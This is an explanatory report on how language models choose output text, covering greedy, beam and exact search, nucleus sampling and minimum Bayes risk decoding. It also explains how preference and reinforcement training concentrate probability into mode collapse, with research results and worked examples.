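A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a special token ends the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Nobody can check every text to find the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe.

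*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step. For the coin, this gives the most probable sequence, because the tosses don't affect one another. In language, the first word changes the probabilities of the words that follow, so greedy decoding can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose a model is translating a greeting and has five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability of the first word | Probability of what follows | Probability of the whole |
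|---|---|---|---|
| Good morning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Good day | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Good afternoon | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Hello | 0.4 | 0.9 (the text ends) | 0.36 |
| Hello there | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks "Good" and then "morning", although "Hello" is the most probable output. *Beam search* reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once. With a beam width of two, it would keep both "Good" and "Hello" after the first step, and would then output "Hello" because it is more probable than any of the longer greetings. In longer texts, beam search can still drop the beginning of the most probable text.

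Stahlberg and Byrne's *exact search* is guaranteed to find the most probable translation, though it is too slow for everyday use. It starts with the translation that beam search found, then explores the alternatives one token at a time. Because adding a token always lowers a text's probability, it can abandon any partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete one so far.

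### When the most probable translation is blank

Stahlberg and Byrne used all three methods to translate 2,169 sentences from English to German with the same model. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one.

| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Blank translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
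| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Greedy decoding and beam search gave usable translations only because they usually failed to find the most probable one. Widening the beam to 100 slightly reduced the share of sentences for which the search missed it, to 53.6%, but the translations became too short and the BLEU score fell.

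A long sentence has many acceptable translations, which share the probability between them, but only one blank translation. If every token in a 20-token translation has a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million, so a blank translation with a probability of one in 100,000 would rank above it. Consistent with this, the most probable translation was blank for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

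Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, since a blank is never an adequate translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on MAP decoding, which means looking for the most probable translation. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. For sentences similar to the training data, those samples covered on average between 16% and 58% of the model's total probability, depending on the languages. For Nepali and Sinhala sentences from other sources, they covered less than 1%. Because the probability is spread so thinly, the single most probable translation reveals very little about what the model has learned.

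Blanks were also rare. Depending on the languages and the source of the sentences, between 3% and 33% of sentences had any blanks among their 1,000 samples, and those that did had 1.2 on average. The random translations were about as long as human ones, whereas beam search usually produced shorter ones. The models had therefore learned how long translations should be, and the search for probable translations introduced the bias towards short ones.

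Both explanations are probably partly right. A blank output can be a model's mode even when the model gives it a realistically tiny probability, so a blank mode doesn't prove that the model is bad. But in Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, a larger and more carefully built model had blank modes for only 25.8% of sentences, which suggests that a model's errors also matter.

### Repetition in open-ended text

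In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue the opening of a web page for up to 200 tokens, a task that leaves a writer more freedom than translation. They generated 5,000 passages with each method and counted how many ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. They also measured *perplexity*, or how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 12 equally probable tokens.

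| | Perplexity | Passages that ended in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Human writing was far less predictable than text from greedy decoding or beam search. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a basic feature of language, because people avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, improving the model won't make its most probable text sound human.

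A feedback loop causes the repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability that the model gave to repeating it again, so once a passage had started to loop, the most probable continuation was another copy. The coin doesn't explain this, since one toss has no effect on the next.

Sampling from all tokens avoided the loops but made the text less predictable than human writing. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are very unlikely at any given point, and the model overestimated their combined probability. A 200-token passage was therefore bound to include some of them. One sampled story about stranded whales included the word "umidauda", apparently the name of an animal.

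Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, removes the least probable tokens. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, here 0.95, and draws from that set. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, it keeps the first three and divides their probabilities by 0.95 so that they add up to 1. This deliberately rules out the rarest tokens to make the text more coherent.

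Another common adjustment is the *temperature* $T$, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

### Excluding bad outputs first

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that researchers gave up on the mode too soon. In their view, a few kinds of bad output can be the most probable even if the model is perfect, but once a search excludes them, the most probable text is often good.

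Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs instead, such as a blank or a copy of the original. A perfect model gives each good translation a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad output $\varepsilon/10$, so the good translations remain more probable as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one third. But a scientific abstract may have $2^{100}$ good versions. Each is then so improbable that a bad output becomes the most probable one if $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 8 in $10^{30}$, as it would in any real data set. Sampling from the same model would produce a bad output only as often as the training data contained one.

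Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable output of several models. It was blank for 57.7% of sentences with a Chinese–English translation model and for 70.7% of instructions with LLaMA-7B, a general language model. With two versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, it was blank for 16% and 7.7% of instructions. When LLaMA-7B's most probable output wasn't blank, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer, as the argument predicts.

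They then searched for the most probable output of a fixed length. For a Chinese headline about an attack in Thailand, the translation model gave an empty output a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at about 1 in 15,000. When the fixed length was long enough, nearly all the most probable outputs were fluent. Stahlberg and Byrne's results agree with this. On the shorter half of their test set, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation had a BLEU score of 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. Excluding only very short outputs wasn't enough, because many of the most probable translations were then just over the minimum length.

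Fixing the length doesn't remove other faults, such as repeating the instruction. For LLaMA-7B, Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to steer beam search towards good outputs. Human judges preferred the results in 55.0% of cases and those of ordinary beam search in 30.5%. This supports the mode less than it seems to, because the classifier learned from a general measure of quality, so it did more than exclude broken outputs, and the experiment didn't compare the results with sampling. Even a fluent mode is only one text, so it doesn't help someone who wants 100 different stories.

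### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz didn't recommend using random samples as translations either. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, single samples averaged 22.4 on their test sentences and beam search 28.6. They recommended *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, an older method that applies expected-utility selection to text:

1. Draw a number of candidate texts at random from the model.
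2. Score each candidate by its average similarity to the others.
3. Return the candidate with the highest average.

The other candidates stand in for the unknown correct text. They are sampled from the model, so they appear in proportion to their probabilities, and a candidate's average similarity to them is an estimate of its expected utility.

Suppose a model produces three translations of a sentence. A simple measure of the similarity between two translations is twice the number of words they share, divided by their combined word count. The first two have six words each and share five, so their similarity is 10/12, or 0.83.

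| Candidate | Model's probability | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting was moved to Friday | 0.002 | 0.83 and 0 | 0.42 |
| The meeting was postponed to Friday | 0.001 | 0.83 and 0.22 | **0.53** |
| They postponed it | 0.006 | 0 and 0.22 | 0.11 |

The method returns the second candidate, although it is the least probable of the three, because it has the most in common with the others. A blank would score zero because it has nothing in common with any of them. Eikema and Aziz note that if similarity were 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the method would reduce to choosing the mode. That similarity measure is equivalent to zero-one loss, which is a strange standard for translation because a different wording can be just as good.

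With 30 samples per sentence, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored 28.8 on the test sentences, about the same as beam search. Eikema and Aziz say that it consistently did better for Nepali and Sinhala, but it did so in only six of eight comparisons in their results. They used METEOR both to choose the translations and to judge them, which gave the method an advantage.

Later research has been more favourable to minimum Bayes risk decoding. According to *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), several studies found that people preferred its translations to those from greedy decoding or nucleus sampling. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quit While You're Ahead* that nearly all the top systems in recent WMT translation competitions generate many candidates and select among them, either when translating or when preparing training data. The two main selection methods are minimum Bayes risk decoding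 and *quality estimation*, in which a separate program scores each candidate independently of the others.

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* also warns against judging translations by the measure used to select them. When Chen and colleagues tested the translation model Hy-MT2, selecting by quality estimation from all 512 candidates scored higher than stopping early on the measure used for selection, but worse on a separate measure that uses a language model as a judge. Minimum Bayes risk decoding showed almost no such decline.

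Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, since comparing 512 candidates with one another takes about 262,000 calculations per sentence. Chen and colleagues made the whole process 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast by generating eight candidates at a time and stopping when the best score settled. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidates per sentence. About 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their possible improvement after 128 candidates.

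The selected text is a central one, like the median grade for an essay, so an unusual but excellent translation usually won't be chosen. The method doesn't bring back variety, because repeating it on the same sentence tends to give similar results. It also can't combine candidates into something better than any of them. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) shows that this is possible when the structure of the answers allows it. Numbers, for instance, can be averaged, even if the average isn't one of the candidates.

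### When greedy decoding is as good or better

Randomness can do harm in tasks that have only one right answer. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A random sample contains about 10 mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. (The paper mistakenly gives a far smaller figure.) But each word is more likely to be right than wrong, so the most probable story has no mistakes.

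*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of whether Microsoft's Phi-4 could write out a tree-structured expression and then recover it. The model succeeded 35.7% of the time with greedy decoding, 30.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 13.9% at a temperature of 1. The success rate fell most for the most deeply nested expressions, probably because they gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

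In many other tests, greedy decoding and sampling give nearly the same results. *EVALOOOP* (2025), which measures how robust models are at programming, reports average scores of 6.38 with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling across 13 models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared the two methods with five models on 500 mathematics problems, and found that sampling changed the measured benefit of step-by-step reasoning by less than one percentage point. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 models on writing programs that build three-dimensional objects, and found no clear difference in quality between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 for the two stronger models. A likely reason is that these models give one token most of the probability at most steps, so sampling usually picks the same token as greedy decoding.

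### Reasoning models that loop

Reasoning models write long texts before they answer, and for some of them greedy decoding causes the repetition that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4%.

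Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with a calculation. Suppose that at some point in a proof, a large model takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. A small model trained on its output can't distinguish the right step from four others, so it gives each of the five a probability of 14% and restating the fact 30%. The five steps have a combined probability of 70%, but restating the fact is the most probable single option, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. Middle outcomes disappear in the same way when they are common as a group but none of them is the most probable option.

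A higher temperature reduces looping but doesn't make the small model better at identifying the right step. The small model's responses stayed longer than the large model's even when they no longer looped.

These loops can distort measurements of ability. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that the same small DeepSeek model solved 61.7% of a set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 12.7% and 31.5%. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found a gap of 12 to 18 percentage points for a DeepSeek model, but at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math. The Qwen gap is probably smaller in the second paper because its Qwen models had been trained further. *Beyond Sharpening* found that 25 steps of training raised the Qwen model's greedy accuracy on another test from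 9.4% to 63.4%. With a related training method, many of the newly correct answers came from changes to the first few tokens that stopped the model from repeating the problem.

### Favouring probable texts as a whole

Greedy decoding favours probable tokens, whereas *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests a method that favours probable texts. The method raises the probability of each complete text to a power greater than 1, rescales the results to add up to 1, and samples from them approximately. In the greeting example, squaring the probabilities of the five outputs and rescaling them raises "Hello" from 0.36 to 0.51. Squaring token by token, as a temperature of 0.5 does, lowers it from 0.36 to 0.30, because "Good" is the more probable first word.

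Karan and Du report that this let models without reasoning training match, and sometimes beat, models trained with reinforcement learning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to follow the rescaled probabilities much more closely, and found that the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They conclude that the method helps by finding texts that are already likely under the model. If so, the probability of a whole text gives some indication of whether its reasoning is correct.

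However, probability isn't a reliable guide to a good answer. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search on 5,975 reasoning questions with three 7-billion-parameter models. When the search ranked partial answers by the probability the model assigned them, it gave no benefit at any beam width. Concentrating on probable texts can also make a model's answers too similar. According to *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), this weakens methods that combine several answers to the same question, because the answers may share the same mistake.

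## How post-training turns probabilities into one answer

Sampling gives varied text only if the model's probabilities are spread over several options. Training a language model to be a chat assistant often concentrates them on one. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time, as if it always chose the most probable option, even though a program still draws each word at random. Researchers call this *mode collapse* when many other answers would have been reasonable.

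Developers build a chat model in two phases. They first train a *base model* to predict ordinary text. The second phase, *post-training*, usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers next train the model on preferences, using pairs of answers that people or other models have compared. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a program rewards the good ones.

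### How a small preference becomes a near certainty

Preference training often relies on a *reward model*, which learns from the comparisons to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. In the usual formula, the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

If 60% of people prefer A, its score is higher than B's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405.

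The language model then learns to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as, known as the *reference model*. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the reference model gives an answer and $\pi(y)$ is the new probability, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the known solution (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

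$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$.

The following table shows the final probability of answer A, which 60% of people prefer, for three starting probabilities:

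| | A starts at 50% | A starts at 10% | A starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 60.0% | 14.3% | 93.1% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 69.2% | 20.0% | 95.3% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 98.3% | 86.5% | 99.8% |

If the two answers start out equally likely, $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 60/40 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the score difference of 0.405 becomes 4.05, which makes A about 58 times as likely as B ($e^{4.05}$). About 98 of 100 random draws would then be A. The same happens with three options. If people's first choices split 45, 26 and 29 among low, middle and high, as in the forecast at the start of this report, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives them probabilities of 98.4%, 0.4% and 1.2%.

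When all answers start out equally likely, $\beta$ works like a sampling temperature applied to people's preferences, but the training builds its effect into the model. Someone who wanted the 60/40 split back would have to sample at a temperature of 10. (The value of $\beta$ means something only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.)

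*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same solution and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is weak in practice. With $\beta = 0.02$, answer B would keep a probability of about one in 640 million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a better emphasis, arguing that maximizing the expected reward causes the collapse and that the penalty only opposes it. Xiao and colleagues show that without any penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. Maximizing expected reward is expected-utility selection with the reward as the utility, so it settles on a single best option and does not reward variety.

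### When the starting model is already lopsided

Xiao and colleagues focus on a different problem, which arises even if $\beta = 1$ and the reward model is perfect. In the table, an answer that 60% of people prefer but that starts with a probability of 10% ends up at only 14.3%. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, and the trained model does too, whatever people prefer.

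To see how common such imbalances are, Xiao and colleagues had two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write two answers to each of many prompts. The reference models usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since longer texts tend to be less probable. If so, the imbalance is weak evidence of a model's opinions, because a model can recommend tea often even if each long answer recommending it is improbable.

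Their correction replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety. The model maximizes the average of $r(y) - \log \pi(y)$, and the solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}},$$

which matches the preference shares exactly and doesn't depend on the reference model. They prove that no other kind of bonus or penalty has this property, apart from extra terms that don't affect the solution.

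Used directly, the correction made OPT-1.3B write nonsense. Its perplexity rose from about 7 to 2,344, probably because meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones and the bonus encourages the model to spread its probability over all of them. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers and the reward model's preferences, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (zero is a perfect match).

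It is less clear that the correction made the output more varied. In the Llama-2-7B test, entropy, which Xiao and colleagues use to measure diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens.

### Models that can describe a distribution but not draw from it

Jang, Kim and Lee tested collapse directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). They told OpenAI's GPT-4o what proportions to produce, asked for one outcome at a time, and repeated the request 200 times at a temperature of 1. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, the model answered A every time. When the target was 50/30/20, the result was 98/2/1 after rounding. When they asked for 1 half the time and 5 the other half, the model gave the same number every time.

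GPT-4o did use the instruction. When Jang and colleagues reversed the first target to 30% A and 70% B, it answered B every time. In effect, it chose the most probable option in the distribution they had asked it to sample.

Raising the temperature couldn't have produced the 70/30 split. When asked for that split, GPT-4o gave A about 2.5 million times the probability of B. Correcting this would have needed a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's service allows at most 2. Without a stated target, A was only about 665 times as probable as B, so asking for a 70/30 split made the model more one-sided.

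Telling the model to use a random procedure didn't help either. In one version, GPT-4o was told to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. Its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 52% of the time.

The same model did well when it could describe the whole distribution in one reply, either by stating the probabilities or by listing 20 outcomes. Jang and colleagues measured the error as the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, if the target is 70/30 and the model returns 100/0, the error is 0.30. Across five targets, the average error was 0.03 for both kinds of description and 0.43 to 0.52 for eight ways of asking for a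 single outcome.

This contrast isn't very surprising, because the prompt had already stated the target and the model only had to repeat it in another form. The 20-item lists weren't random samples, since their order was almost identical between replies. This suggests that the model was composing a list with the right proportions. When the list had only one item, the error returned.

### The change at each stage of training

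Jang and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the post-trained Llama came closer than its base model to a 70/30 target.

The error grew at every stage of post-training in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about two fifths of the increase, although it uses no reward.

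One weakness of these comparisons is that the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the post-trained models' prompts included none. Jang and colleagues avoided this in a further test by keeping the prompt the same and adding the changes from post-training to the base model's weights a quarter at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them, and to 0.519 when they scaled the changes up to 125%. Not all further training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code, but no instruction training, had an error of 0.168.

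### Results on newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five other models, including four from late 2025 and early 2026. The table shows how often each model gave its most common answer.

| | Target 70/30 | Target 50/30/20 | Random number from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sampling | 70% | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 95% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
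| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 66% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 72% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 99% | 89% |

The word "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for some of these results. GPT-5.4 came fairly close to the 70/30 target, and on the 50/30/20 target, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 spread their responses across all three answers more evenly than GPT-4o did. But every model failed most of the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 attempts. All five models could write a list of 20 outcomes in nearly the right proportions.

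*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (June 2026) found related problems when it gave models choices between equivalent options, where random choices would be spread evenly. Claude 4.6 in English and Kimi K2.5 in Chinese tended to choose by position or alphabetical order. When the options differed only in their labels, most models favoured C. These results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

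### What collapse does to a simulated survey

To test whether collapse matters in practice, Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point answer scale and known results. For each question, they had GPT-4o answer once as each of 100 people, briefly described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The error against the real survey averaged 0.46. When they instead asked GPT-4o what share of the public would give each answer, the error was 0.22.

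They also asked some questions 50 times with the same description. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical. Real people who share those six characteristics still disagree, and a method that gives them all the same answer loses that disagreement.

Poorly chosen descriptions don't explain the gap, because descriptions of people who had answered each question gave an error of 0.48. The model's ignorance of particular topics doesn't explain it either. On the 25 questions where the model's direct estimates were worst, those estimates had an error of 0.34, against 0.49 for the simulated people. Direct estimates also did better than simulated people with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The survey test didn't include GPT-5.4 or the other newer models.

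Some simulations need an answer from each person, not just an overall estimate. For those, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the placement of the description. This reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety wasn't just noise. Varying only the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

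### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that training on preferences favours one of several equally good answers because the people who compare answers prefer familiar text. They tested this on a data set in which people had rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness, using 6,874 pairs whose two answers had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability as more helpful.

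They represent this by splitting the reward into the answer's real value and a bonus for being typical:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Substituting this into the earlier solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

If two jokes are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, and training raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose the base model gives the familiar joke a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 6, so people's slight preference for the familiar joke raises its probability to 0.92 and lowers the other's to 0.08.

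The ratings support a positive $\alpha$, estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. But those estimates use the average predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in training. Clarity may also explain part of the estimated effect, since answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful.

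Errors in the reward model could have the same effect without any such bias. If people like two answers equally but the reward model mistakenly scores one 0.405 higher, $\beta = 0.1$ again produces a 98/2 split. The *Artificial Hivemind* study, described below, provides some evidence of such errors. It collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality.

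### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after the remedy it proposes, a change to the prompt. Someone who wants a joke about coffee asks the model for five, each with its probability. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five is a varied set. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The table shows the average diversity of the results, measured by differences in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

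| | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The method's output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from asking for one answer at a time. Most of that gain came from asking for several answers together, which alone provided 59% of the improvement for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Human raters also found the method's results more varied, but for jokes they rated the plain list almost as varied (2.93 against 3.01 on a four-point scale).

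*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking models to include probabilities with their answers. Models were asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, and the test measured the share of possible answers that appeared. GPT-4o covered 92.8% with a plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities, while Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 93.8%. The probabilities are still useful for drawing a single answer in realistic proportions, because an ordinary random-number generator can use them to make the draw. In Jang and colleagues' survey test, Verbalized Sampling had an error of 0.23, practically the same as that of their own direct estimates.

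### Different models, similar answers

Models trained on much the same text will tend to favour the same answer if each favours its most probable one. Two models that sample independently from a 60/40 split between two answers agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If training sharpens both to 98.3/1.7, they agree about 97% of the time, so using several models would add very little variety.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and measured similarity with a program that converts text to numbers representing its meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases,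 DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "with bold, eye-catching".

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. They identified pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had similarities above 0.8. Answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they still converge, but less than the original comparison suggests.

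The best-known example concerns requests for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the comparisons in 2,150 of the original answers and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, which suggests a single dominant answer more than two main groups. A river also appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models.

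Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and people asked for one metaphor might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also found that rewording the request, for instance to ask for something that avoids clichés, could lower the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

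### Collapse without a reward

The formula for reward training can't fully explain the collapse, because models also collapse without reward training. According to its developer's public description, the Mistral model in Jang and colleagues' comparison had only supervised fine-tuning, yet its error more than doubled.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests three versions of Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo-2, on 15 tasks. "Think" learned to reason at length by imitating two other models, and "Instruct" learned from a wider range of sources. "RL-Zero" was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

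| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both Think and Instruct. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered some of the lost diversity, which suggests that the choice of example answers matters a lot. A model trained on narrow examples will give narrow answers even if it reproduces the examples perfectly. In that case, training has taught the model a different distribution rather than exaggerated a small preference.

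Other evidence points to the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. It also cites a study by Liu, which found, contrary to Karouzos and colleagues, that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. Both findings can be right if the models were trained on different examples.

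The RL-Zero result doesn't rule out rewards as a cause of collapse, because its rewards came mostly from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where every correct answer can earn the same reward. Under the formula, equal rewards don't favour one correct answer over another. A reward model trained on human preferences, however, ranks acceptable answers, and Instruct lost a further 23 points during preference training. The examples that Think imitated also came from models that had been through post-training, so it may have copied a collapse that rewards had caused in those models.

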